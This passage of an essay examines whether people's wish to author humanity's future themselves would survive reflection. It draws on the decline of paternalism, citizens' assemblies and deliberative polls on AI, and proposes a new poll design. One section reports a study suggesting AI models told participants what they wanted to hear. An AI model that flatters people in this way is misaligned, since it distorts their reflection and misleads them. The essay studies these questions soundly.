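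Finally, interviewers should ask people how much better the AI's future would have to be before they preferred it. If most people in Denmark and Vietnam preferred the self-authored future when the two were equally good, but the Vietnamese would give it up for two extra years of healthy life and the Danes only for ten, both countries would share the wish, but the Danes would hold it more strongly. Interviewers could return a month later, after people had talked it over with their families, to see which answers were only first reactions.

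## What the decline of paternalism shows

Defenders of self-authorship can point to the decline of paternalism. Husbands, colonial governments, doctors and legal guardians once made large decisions for other people and said it was for those people's good. After centuries of argument in some societies, they have lost much of that power. If long reflection has repeatedly led people to stop deciding for competent adults and for whole peoples, even longer reflection might strengthen the wish for humanity to author its own future.

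This argument works only if reflection caused the change, and not wealth, power or fashion. It also requires that the reasons that moved people apply to a guardian that is honest and really does know better.

### Doctors and husbands

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that 90% of 219 Chicago doctors generally did not tell patients they had cancer. In 1977 Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 699 staff at a university hospital. Only 264 replied, but 97% of them preferred to tell patients (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). The table adds earlier results from *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, including three polls of the American public.

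| Year | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | The public | 63% said a person with cancer should be told |
| 1953 | 442 Philadelphia doctors | 31% always told patients |
| 1955 | The public | 64% said a person with cancer should be told |
| 1960 | 5,000 doctors | 16% always told patients |
| 1961 | 219 Chicago doctors | 90% generally did not tell patients |
| 1962 | The public | 60% said a person with cancer should be told |
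| 1977 | 264 university-hospital doctors | 97% preferred to tell patients |

Most of the public already wanted doctors to tell patients their diagnosis, so doctors were adopting the majority view. They don't seem to have changed their views by studying the question. Doctors in both surveys relied mainly on clinical experience but drew opposite conclusions from it, and the later group thought research less likely to change their minds than the earlier group had. Cancer treatment had also improved, and American courts had begun to require informed consent. According to *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?*, the causes of the decline of medical paternalism are notoriously hard to identify.

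Paternalism has not declined equally everywhere. In Japan, doctors began telling patients their diagnosis in the early 1990s but often still conceal a poor prognosis, as *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* explains. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that Korean Americans and Mexican Americans were more likely than other Americans to want the family to decide about life support. It advised doctors to ask patients whether they wanted to make such decisions themselves. A patient who answers that her daughter should decide is still choosing who makes the decision.

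Husbands lost their authority more slowly. Under English common law a wife could own very little and usually could not make contracts, until Parliament changed this in stages, mainly in 1870 and 1882. West German husbands had the final say in family matters until 1958, and French husbands could stop their wives from taking a job until 1965. In Switzerland the husband remained the legal head of the family until 1988. Swiss voters approved the new marriage law in 1985 with 54.7% in favour, but a later survey suggested that most men who voted had opposed it. Swiss women had been able to vote nationally only since 1971, so the law may have changed because wives could now vote rather than because husbands had reconsidered.

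### Colonies and guardianship

Decolonisation is the closest of the four cases to self-authorship, because it is the only one in which a whole people gained control of its course. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations placed some territories under the tutelage of "advanced nations" on the grounds that the people living there were not yet able to stand by themselves. The United Nations' *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) rejected that reasoning, stating that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying ...". The General Assembly adopted it by 89 votes to none, but Britain, France and the United States were among the nine countries that abstained, so the vote does not show that the main colonial powers had come to agree.

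The word "pretext" suggests that the drafters doubted the guardians' sincerity, with reason. After 52 years of Belgian rule, the Congo became independent that June with fewer than thirty university graduates. If a guardian keeps people unprepared and then cites their unpreparedness as grounds for staying in charge, those people can object even if they don't value authorship for its own sake. But the declaration also says that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and does not make this right depend on how badly anyone has governed them.

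In 2014, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities made the even bolder claim that governments should abolish guardianship for disabled adults and support them in making their own decisions instead (*General comment No. 1*, on the 2006 convention of the same name). In many countries, a court can appoint a guardian to make legally binding decisions for an adult with, say, an intellectual disability. A supporter might instead explain a lease in plain language or help someone tell a bank what she wants. If nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee says others should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests. It also says people have a right to take risks and make mistakes.

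Governments have accepted only part of this. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely replaced guardianship of disabled adults with support, and nearly 40 US states recognise supported decision-making in law, according to *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline*. But Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands and Norway formally reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making, as *Get Well Enough to Make the Right Decision for Themselves* reports. The committee has found that many people in Finland still have guardians (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

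Some of the resistance is principled. Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Mental capacity*, argue that some people cannot make a particular decision even with support, and that the law needs a way to respond. They note that the English courts, Germany's constitutional court and the European Court of Human Rights all still ask whether a person can make the decision at hand. They also cite a former member of another UN committee, who fears that the absolute rule endangers people with moderate or severe dementia. Here, long and careful reflection has led to a dispute about where paternalism should stop rather than a rejection of all of it.

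### How a trend could be evidence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that such changes might reflect more than fashion. Over the centuries, he says, people in nearly every country have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the exclusion of women. In his view, these changes all fit one outlook, in which people are moral equals, their dignity deserves respect and needless coercion is wrong. Huemer thinks this would be a strange coincidence unless the outlook were correct and people were slowly discovering it.

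In his account, a few people in each generation see slightly past the prejudices of their time. John Locke defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists. Once most people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could go further. We can use this account of gradual correction without accepting objective moral truths. It would be enough if people who kept correcting their mistakes kept moving in the same direction.

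Critics of Huemer reply that the changes were not independent. Campaigners for one cause copied the arguments of another, India's independence movement inspired others, and many countries grew richer and more industrial at about the same time. If they are right, the four cases are weaker evidence. Suppose each case is twice as likely if reflection favours self-authorship as if it doesn't. Four independent cases would multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which raises a 50% chance to about 94%. If one common cause produced all four, they would count as a single case, and the chance would rise only to about 67%.

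The history of slavery also makes the direction of change look less inevitable. The historian Christopher Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that many civilisations questioned slavery, but that a lasting movement to abolish it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If reflection reliably led to abolitionism, we would expect several such movements. Huemer replies to economic explanations that rich and secure aristocrats were seldom liberal, and that the decline of plantation farming would not explain why women got the vote. His reply counts against wealth as the whole explanation, but not against a combination of wealth and imitation.

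Huemer's outlook also does not amount to support for self-authorship. The provided future already offers equality and almost no coercion, so only respect for dignity might count against it. People disagree about whether dignity requires having a say in humanity's future.

### Telling reflection from power

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, judges a change by how it came about, because it would be circular to call it progress just because we like where it led. On her account, a change deserves more trust if it happened because people reduced their biases or tried out new ways of living and learned from the results.

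Anderson thinks unaccountable power is a major source of bias. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, recounts Anderson's example of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French opponent of slavery who still wanted emancipation to be gradual. He imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly, even though he knew about the masters' cruelty. After emancipation, many white observers took falling sugar production and shorter working hours as proof that freed people were unfit for freedom, but the freed people were growing food for themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. In her 2014 lecture *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson argues that people are more likely to correct such biases when everyone affected by a social experiment such as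 emancipation helps to design and interpret it.

On this view, power and reflection can both explain the same change. Swiss husbands may have lost because their wives could vote, but a decision about marriage is badly informed if it leaves out wives. Similarly, the votes of the 43 African and Asian countries that sponsored the 1960 declaration brought in knowledge of colonial rule that the rulers lacked or preferred to ignore.

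Tam doubts that Anderson's account fits Anderson's main example. Enslaved people did not take part as equals in the British campaign that ended the slave trade in 1807, and many Britons already knew that slavery was wrong. Tam argues that the campaigners succeeded by making the trade a matter of national shame. If she is right, concern for honour can drive a change that later looks like moral learning. Governments today may likewise sign declarations about self-determination because respectable governments do.

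Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, explain why moral gains come and go. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only when they detect predators. People who feel safe can extend moral concern to strangers, while people who believe they face threats tend to withdraw it, even if the belief is false. Buchanan and Powell also think people can examine and revise the norms they live by, and that this ability has helped cause moral progress. In a review of the book, the philosopher Allan Gibbard agrees, but points out that people could revise their norms for the worse, so we still need to know why reflection would improve norms rather than worsen them.

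Their theory implies that people under a benevolent superintelligence should readily extend moral concern to others, because they would be extremely safe. But the theory is only about whose interests people care about, so it doesn't predict whether they would want to make their own decisions. Safe people might become more generous towards strangers, animals and future generations, and therefore want whichever ruler would look after those groups best, even if that meant giving up self-authorship.

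### Where paternalism has grown

Although some forms of paternalism have declined, governments now protect people from themselves in ways that hardly existed 150 years ago. The Australian state of Victoria made seat belts compulsory in 1970, and many governments followed. Australian employers have had to pay into nearly all their workers' pensions since 1992, and the rate is now 12% of earnings. Since 2012 British employers have had to enrol most workers in a pension unless they opt out, and only about one in ten opts out. Oregon's voters ended criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of hard drugs in 2020, but its legislature restored them in 2024. In 2025 the Maldives banned tobacco for life for everyone born from 2007 onwards.

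These laws are good evidence against a general trend towards leaving adults alone. They are weaker evidence against self-authorship, because voters who require themselves to wear seat belts are making a collective decision. The main decline has been in one group's permanent authority over another, such as that of husbands over wives or Belgians over Congolese. That pattern is better evidence that people want to share in decisions than that they want to be left alone.

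Democratic decline is more damaging. Huemer wrote that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe". But according to the V-Dem Institute, the world had 91 autocracies and 88 democracies by the end of 2024, and about 72% of people lived in autocracies. It was the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies.

Defenders of the historical argument can say that leaders usually weaken democracy by capturing courts and newspapers rather than by persuading citizens in a fair debate. In a chapter on moral regression, Buchanan and Powell add that gains can erode when people believe conditions have turned harsh, even when they haven't. Both replies are plausible, but we can't fairly attribute every advance to reflection and every retreat to fear or force. Some voters knowingly chose strong leaders, and force also played a large part in ending colonial rule.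 If we judge advances and retreats by the same standard, the record shows a real but uneven movement away from paternalism, to which reflection contributed an unknown amount.

### What was wrong with the old guardians

Even if reflection alone had caused the decline of paternalism, it might have discredited only bad guardians. Husbands gained control of their wives' property, and colonial powers took rubber, copper and soldiers. Even people who give authorship no weight will want to be rid of a guardian who makes outcomes worse. The fall of such guardians therefore doesn't show whether people valued authorship or just had good reason to distrust those guardians.

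We learn more from guardians who meant well and knew more than the people in their care. Doctors are the best example of the four, since most of them presumably wanted to spare their patients pain, and they knew no less about cancer in 1977 than in 1961. They lost the authority to keep a diagnosis secret while their medical expertise was growing. But that expertise did not always tell them what a patient wanted to hear. *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* found that 98.1% of patients wanted to know even if their illness was terminal, while about one doctor in seven thought their patients would want only the family to know, or would not want to know at all. A superintelligence would not make that mistake. It also tells people the truth in the provided future, so it already gives them what patients most clearly demanded.

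The disability committee comes closer to valuing choice apart from its results. A right to make mistakes protects choices that turn out worse than a guardian's would have, which suggests a *w* large enough to outweigh a somewhat better outcome. But even this right has an instrumental explanation. Courts and relatives often misjudge what disabled people can do, so a firm rule against overriding them might produce better lives overall, despite worse results in some cases. That reason would not apply to a guardian that never misjudged anyone.

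One colonial case comes closer to separating the motives. New Zealand has governed Tokelau, three Pacific atolls with about 1,500 people, since the 1920s, and by the 2000s it was encouraging them to govern themselves. It offered to continue its aid, and the islanders would have remained New Zealand citizens. Self-government needed a two-thirds majority and fell short twice, with 60% of the vote in 2006 and 64% in 2007. Most voters therefore wanted self-government even though they had little to fear from New Zealand. Some who voted no may have doubted that the aid would last, and some who voted yes may have expected better government from neighbours than from officials thousands of kilometres away. Still, the divided vote may suggest that reflection has no single obvious answer when the guardian is decent.

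### Parents and children

Parents know better than small children, and hardly anyone thinks reflection will end their authority. But that authority shrinks as the child grows. In 1985 Britain's highest court held that a child under 16 could consent to medical treatment if she understood it well enough. At 18 she can sign a lease or marry without her parents' consent.

Parental authority ends when a child becomes competent enough to run her own life, even if her parents are still wiser than she is. Her mother may be a 55-year-old judge who would manage her money and choose her friends much better than she will. If the same standard applies to humanity, a superintelligence can't justify ruling people merely by being wiser than they are. It would have to show that they were not competent enough to run their own affairs.

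How much competence people need to decide for themselves depends on what is at stake. An 18-year-old may legally choose a foolish career but may not fly an airliner without training. Similarly, humanity might be competent to decide what to do with Mars and the wilderness, but not to control the means of making new plagues without oversight. That would justify a guardian with power over plagues, and perhaps over a few other dangers that could end humanity's future, but not one that also chose what people did with Mars.

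The comparison becomes less reassuring if humanity never grows up. Parents expect their authority to end, and good parents work towards that. CEV similarly assumes that people would grow wiser together. But a superintelligence might find that the decisions facing civilisation grew harder faster than people improved, so that people were never ready to make them. Humanity would then resemble the adults whom Ruck Keene and colleagues describe, who can't make certain decisions even with help. Even so, under the disability committee's standard, a superintelligence acting as guardian would have to follow its best interpretation of what people wanted, including any wish to choose for themselves where they could, rather than simply give them the future it thought best.

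People have also used the comparison with children dishonestly. The governments that ran the League's territories helped to judge when the inhabitants were ready for self-rule, and they benefited from answering "not yet". This history is a reason for caution about real AI systems, but it isn't an objection to the case of a benevolent AI, which would judge honestly.

The record supports a limited role for a guardian that really is wiser. It could tell people the truth, explain their options and help them carry out what they decided. It could step in where a mistake would be disastrous and irreversible, and it should work towards being needed less. Reflective people have come to demand roughly this of doctors and of those who care for disabled adults, even where the helper is kind and knows more. But they came to demand it of helpers who made mistakes, so the record can't show whether they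 would still insist on it with a helper that made none, or how many lives they would give up to keep it.

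## What citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI show

When opinion changes over centuries, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from reflection and how much from power, wealth or imitation. It is easier in a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll, because the organisers know what people read, which experts they heard and how long they talked. Ordinary people spend a few days learning about a subject, listening to opposing arguments and thinking about it harder than usual, which is a modest version of idealized reflection. Several countries have held these events on AI.

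### How the two methods work

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes it, researchers first survey a random sample of the public. They then give participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups, and let them question experts who disagree with one another. Participants don't have to agree on anything. Afterward, the researchers repeat the survey to measure how opinions changed.

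Organisers of a citizens' assembly also choose members by lottery, usually adjusting it so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. But the members write recommendations and vote on them. These recommendations show what the group could agree on, though not whether anybody changed their mind. However, members can raise a concern that no researcher thought to ask about.

Opinions can also move for reasons unrelated to deliberation, so a good poll includes a control group that answers the same questions without deliberating. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after the boom, with no organised deliberation in between. In the later survey, far fewer people wanted AI to decide medical diagnoses or prisoner releases, with humans stepping in only when necessary. Suppose support for human control rose from 60% to 72%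 among people who deliberated, and from 60% to 68% in a control group over the same period. Deliberation would then account for only 4 of the 12 percentage points.

### The Swiss assembly

The assembly that came closest to discussing self-authorship met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers wrote to 7,000 residents, and 734 answered a survey about AI. Of those, 177 were willing to take part for four days, and the organisers drew 40 members from this group.

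Over two weekends, the members heard from specialists and two national parliamentarians, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, a levy on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, and more money for sport and the arts so that people keep meeting in person.

In the report's preamble, the members say they do not support AI making decisions in their place, and call for limits on how far AI systems can decide things by themselves. They summed this up as "AI, good servant, bad master". This view is about who is in charge rather than privacy or jobs, so it is some evidence that people who have thought about AI for four days still want humans to decide.

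The assembly is weaker evidence than the slogan suggests. The organisers drew the preamble from remarks that members made spontaneously at the end, and none of the 20 proposals limits what AI may decide. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a short summary for the public, overstates the prominence of "meaningful human control" by presenting it as central to the proposals. The slogan also echoes the proverb that fire is a good servant but a bad master. Fire is a bad master because it is destructive, and people who repeat the proverb may never have considered a master that did no damage.

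We also can't tell whether deliberation produced this view, because the survey beforehand had no question on whether AI should make decisions for people. But demand for control was already high in that survey: 70% of respondents wanted the authorities to regulate AI strictly, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

In an exit survey, 39 members reported on average a more favourable view of AI than they had started with, and the change was statistically significant. If they had refused to let AI decide for them only because they disliked AI, we would expect the refusal to weaken as the dislike did. Nobody measured the refusal at the start, so it may have weakened, but it was still strong enough at the end for the members to put it in their preamble.

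### A Norwegian poll with a control group

Norway provides better evidence of change. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, report a deliberative poll held in 2022 about three public decisions: where to settle refugees, whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and whom to release from prison on parole. There were 118 people who deliberated and 89 in a control group. They rated their support for using AI in each decision from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the averages:

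| Use of AI | Deliberators before | Deliberators after | Controls before | Controls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Support rose by about 0.9 points among people who deliberated and hardly changed among those who did not. The average view on parole went from slight opposition to slight support.

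This seems to favour the view that the wish for human control fades as people learn more. But the questions were about using AI "when deciding", which leaves open whether an official would still have the last word. The Norwegian government would also still set the aims. Someone can let an algorithm match refugees to towns and still insist that Norwegians decide how many refugees to admit. So the poll shows people becoming more willing to delegate the means, as they already do with pilots and central banks, but it didn't cover whether they would delegate the choice of aims.

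The Norwegian and Swiss results agree, and *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, also cites earlier research finding that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. Some of the resistance to AI in surveys probably comes from unfamiliarity and would disappear on reflection.

### Assemblies in 2026

In the spring of 2026, 29 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their county government should use AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 35 recommendations received the 80% support needed to pass, including one that humans should always make final decisions. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes this rule more narrowly: AI alone should not make decisions that affect people's rights or benefits.

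The members' reasons seem to have been mixed. One group was surprised to learn that the county already used an AI tool to help its emergency operators. One member felt that people in an emergency would want to rely on "a human mind". Another mentioned bias. Members also argued about whether the county should drop a system when its error rate passed 15% or 5%. People who argue about error rates are worried about mistakes, so a system that made none would satisfy them.

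A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, got 79% support, one vote short of passing if all 29 members voted. The 80% support for human final decisions looks more impressive given that members did not simply approve everything that favoured humans. But nobody surveyed them on the point beforehand, and several had arrived strongly opposed to AI. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything". By the end she accepted that this was not an option and saw that AI could help with translation.

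North Rhine-Westphalia, in Germany, held an assembly of 78 people on care in old age from April to June 2026. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, members recommended a chatbot that could answer questions and submit applications for care, and the widespread use of robots in nursing homes. They also wanted local people, such as neighbourhood nurses, to be available alongside the chatbot. They welcomed AI into a very personal part of life, but they had been asked how AI could support a self-determined old age, a question that already assumes the old person is in charge.

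### Human control, privacy and liability

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run the largest series of deliberative polls on AI, but most of them don't address whether people want humanity to choose its own future. The lab's *AI Wearables*, for example, reports on 550 people in the United States and India who discussed privacy and user controls for devices such as smart glasses. Someone who wants to stop a stranger's glasses from recording them may have no view on who should choose humanity's future.

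In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national poll on regulating AI. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions about people, such as those that employers, hospitals and landlords use. The topics included consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that build and use these systems.

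The control groups make this a strong design for measuring changes of opinion about liability. But a sharp rise in support for making landlords liable might not reflect a wish for human control, because people who want compensation when an algorithm wrongly rejects them as tenants might be happy with an algorithm that never made that mistake. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, also let people appeal some decisions to a human where technically feasible. Support for that right would be closer to a wish for human control, though an appeal mainly corrects mistakes in one person's case.

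The following month, the lab's Industry-Wide Forum brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as having the agent ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) also says that people accepted more autonomy when they kept such controls.

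As in the Global Dialogues survey on agents, people seem to want final approval mostly to protect their own money and health. If an agent never made a mistake, its user might soon find the requests for approval a nuisance. Stanford has announced a larger forum for 2026, and it would be useful to include a question about who should make collective decisions.

### Reflecting with an AI

A four-day assembly is expensive to run, and most people will never be invited to one, but they could talk a question through with an AI. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether doing so changes people's minds in the same way that deliberation does.

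The study used 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls in the United States, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and chatbots. It recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each of them one of 12 topics and one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the AI, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone gave their views on the proposals before and after the conversation.

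Proposals that had gained more support among people who deliberated in the earlier polls also tended to gain more support, on average, among people who talked to an AI. Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence of this pattern in the control group, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it.

But the AI conversations did not bring people's views closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the deliberative polls, but was practically unchanged after the AI conversations. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which someone with opposite politics is less likely to do.

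If a ten-minute chat and a weekend of discussion push opinion in the same direction, the direction probably doesn't depend entirely on the method. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that different ways of reflecting lead to similar conclusions. However, we can't infer from a correlation across 65 proposals what would happen with a new one, and none of the 65 was about who should choose humanity's future. Flattery would be especially unhelpful on that question, because it would make people more confident in what they already wanted, whether that was for humans to decide or to be looked after.

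The six models also had strikingly similar effects. That would reassure a company worried about bias in its own model, but reflecting with six models may be closer to using one method than six. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore mentions an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with people in 88 countries. Some models were more individualist or more secular than any of those societies, and the models tended to narrow the range of human moral views. If billions of people reflected with such models and then agreed about self-authorship, the agreement might come from the models. Landemore would use AI to consult the world quickly, but have people discuss and correct the results among themselves.

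AI can also help people reflect without making their opinions shift more. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected with an AI's guidance before a group discussion. Their views changed by an average of 0.73 points over the whole process, about as much as in the two comparison conditions (0.76 and 0.79). Such a tool could help people prepare to discuss self-authorship with little risk of steering them towards an answer.

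Replacing the participants with AI works less well. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built AI agents from the records of real survey respondents, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. A superintelligence would presumably do much better, but for now we can't use simulated citizens to learn what real ones would conclude, even on a single question of energy policy.

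### What nobody has asked

Participants in these events discussed existing tools, which make mistakes and have owners, and none of the events asked them to consider the benevolent-AI case. The ninth round of Global Dialogues came closer by telling people to assume that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans, but it was an ordinary survey, without days of briefing and discussion.

Organisers also decide what people talk about. In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes complained that the facilitators kept dismissing concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on the subject in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. Some members had a more basic complaint. After seeing the list of AI tools the county already used, one asked, "Why are we here if they're already using this s***?" An assembly on how to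 use AI has little room to discuss whether to use it, and even less to discuss whether AI should govern.

The people who take part are also unusual. The Norwegian researchers drew about 24,000 names and recruited 207 people, less than 1%. In Switzerland 2.5% of those invited volunteered, and in North Rhine-Westphalia 7.5% applied. The Norwegian participants resembled the population in many ways, but 81% of them had voted in the previous national election, compared with 69% of the others. Someone who gives up two weekends to discuss public policy probably cares more about having a say than someone who ignores the invitation. Correcting for age and education doesn't remove that difference. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page about the Norwegian project, reports that more people are willing to come if they are paid more and don't have to reveal their views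 in public.

Taking part in an assembly may also create the attachment to self-authorship that researchers want to measure. Members argue, compromise and put their names to a joint text, which is self-authorship on a small scale. After four days of this, the Swiss members praised "collective human intelligence" and pointed out that they had deliberated without using AI. They may have learned something true about the value of deciding together, or they may just have enjoyed the experience.

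### A poll that would test the wish

A deliberative poll could directly ask the missing question, which is whether self-authorship matters when the AI is trustworthy. In the online essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to questions about what a society values and poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures. The self-authorship question is about values, since participants would not have to judge whether any real system deserved trust.

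The central question could read: "Imagine two futures. In both, people are equally healthy, safe and free to run their own lives. In one, humans made the large decisions about humanity's direction. In the other, a completely trustworthy AI made those decisions, and humans could not change them. Which future is better, or are they equally good?" Half the participants would read about the AI's future first. A second question would ask how many extra years of healthy life the AI would have to provide before they preferred its future. A third would ask whether they had managed to assume that the AI was trustworthy.

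To attract people who don't enjoy politics, the invitation would offer good pay and mention only "a question about the long-term future". Researchers would then divide 2,000 people at random into five groups of 400:

- a control group that only answers the surveys
- people who read the briefing alone
- people who discuss it with an AI
- people who discuss it in small groups, as in an ordinary deliberative poll
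- people who do the same in assemblies, and also write a joint statement for their national parliament

The first day would cover real AI and its dangers, so that people could voice their distrust and hear answers. On the second day, they would assume those dangers were gone. Supporters of human self-authorship and supporters of caring only about outcomes would each write their own case and check the other's for accuracy. The first side might argue that a people governed justly by a foreign power still lacks something, and the second that one vote in eight billion is hardly worth a single child's life. Half of each reflecting group would start with the case for self-authorship, and the other half with the case for outcomes.

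The two-factor study of housing cooperatives would show better than this poll what people will pay to make a real decision themselves. This poll would show what happens to the wish when they think about it. Compared with the control group, the main possible results would mean different things:

| Preference for the human-directed future | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Holds steady or rises in all four reflecting groups | The wish survives reflection |
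| Falls in all four | The wish fades |
| Depends on which case people met first | Reflection does not settle the matter |
| Rises only in the assemblies | Taking part creates the attachment |

With 400 people in each group, a difference of less than about seven percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. Discussion within groups would make the figures somewhat less precise. The researchers should therefore publish in advance how large a change they would count as real.

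They should also ask everyone again after a month and after a year, including the control group. On their last day, the Snohomish members exchanged phone numbers and took a group photograph, and people in that friendly mood may well think highly of human self-government. A year later, they would have forgotten some of the arguments and most of the names, so a preference that remained would be harder to attribute to the mood.
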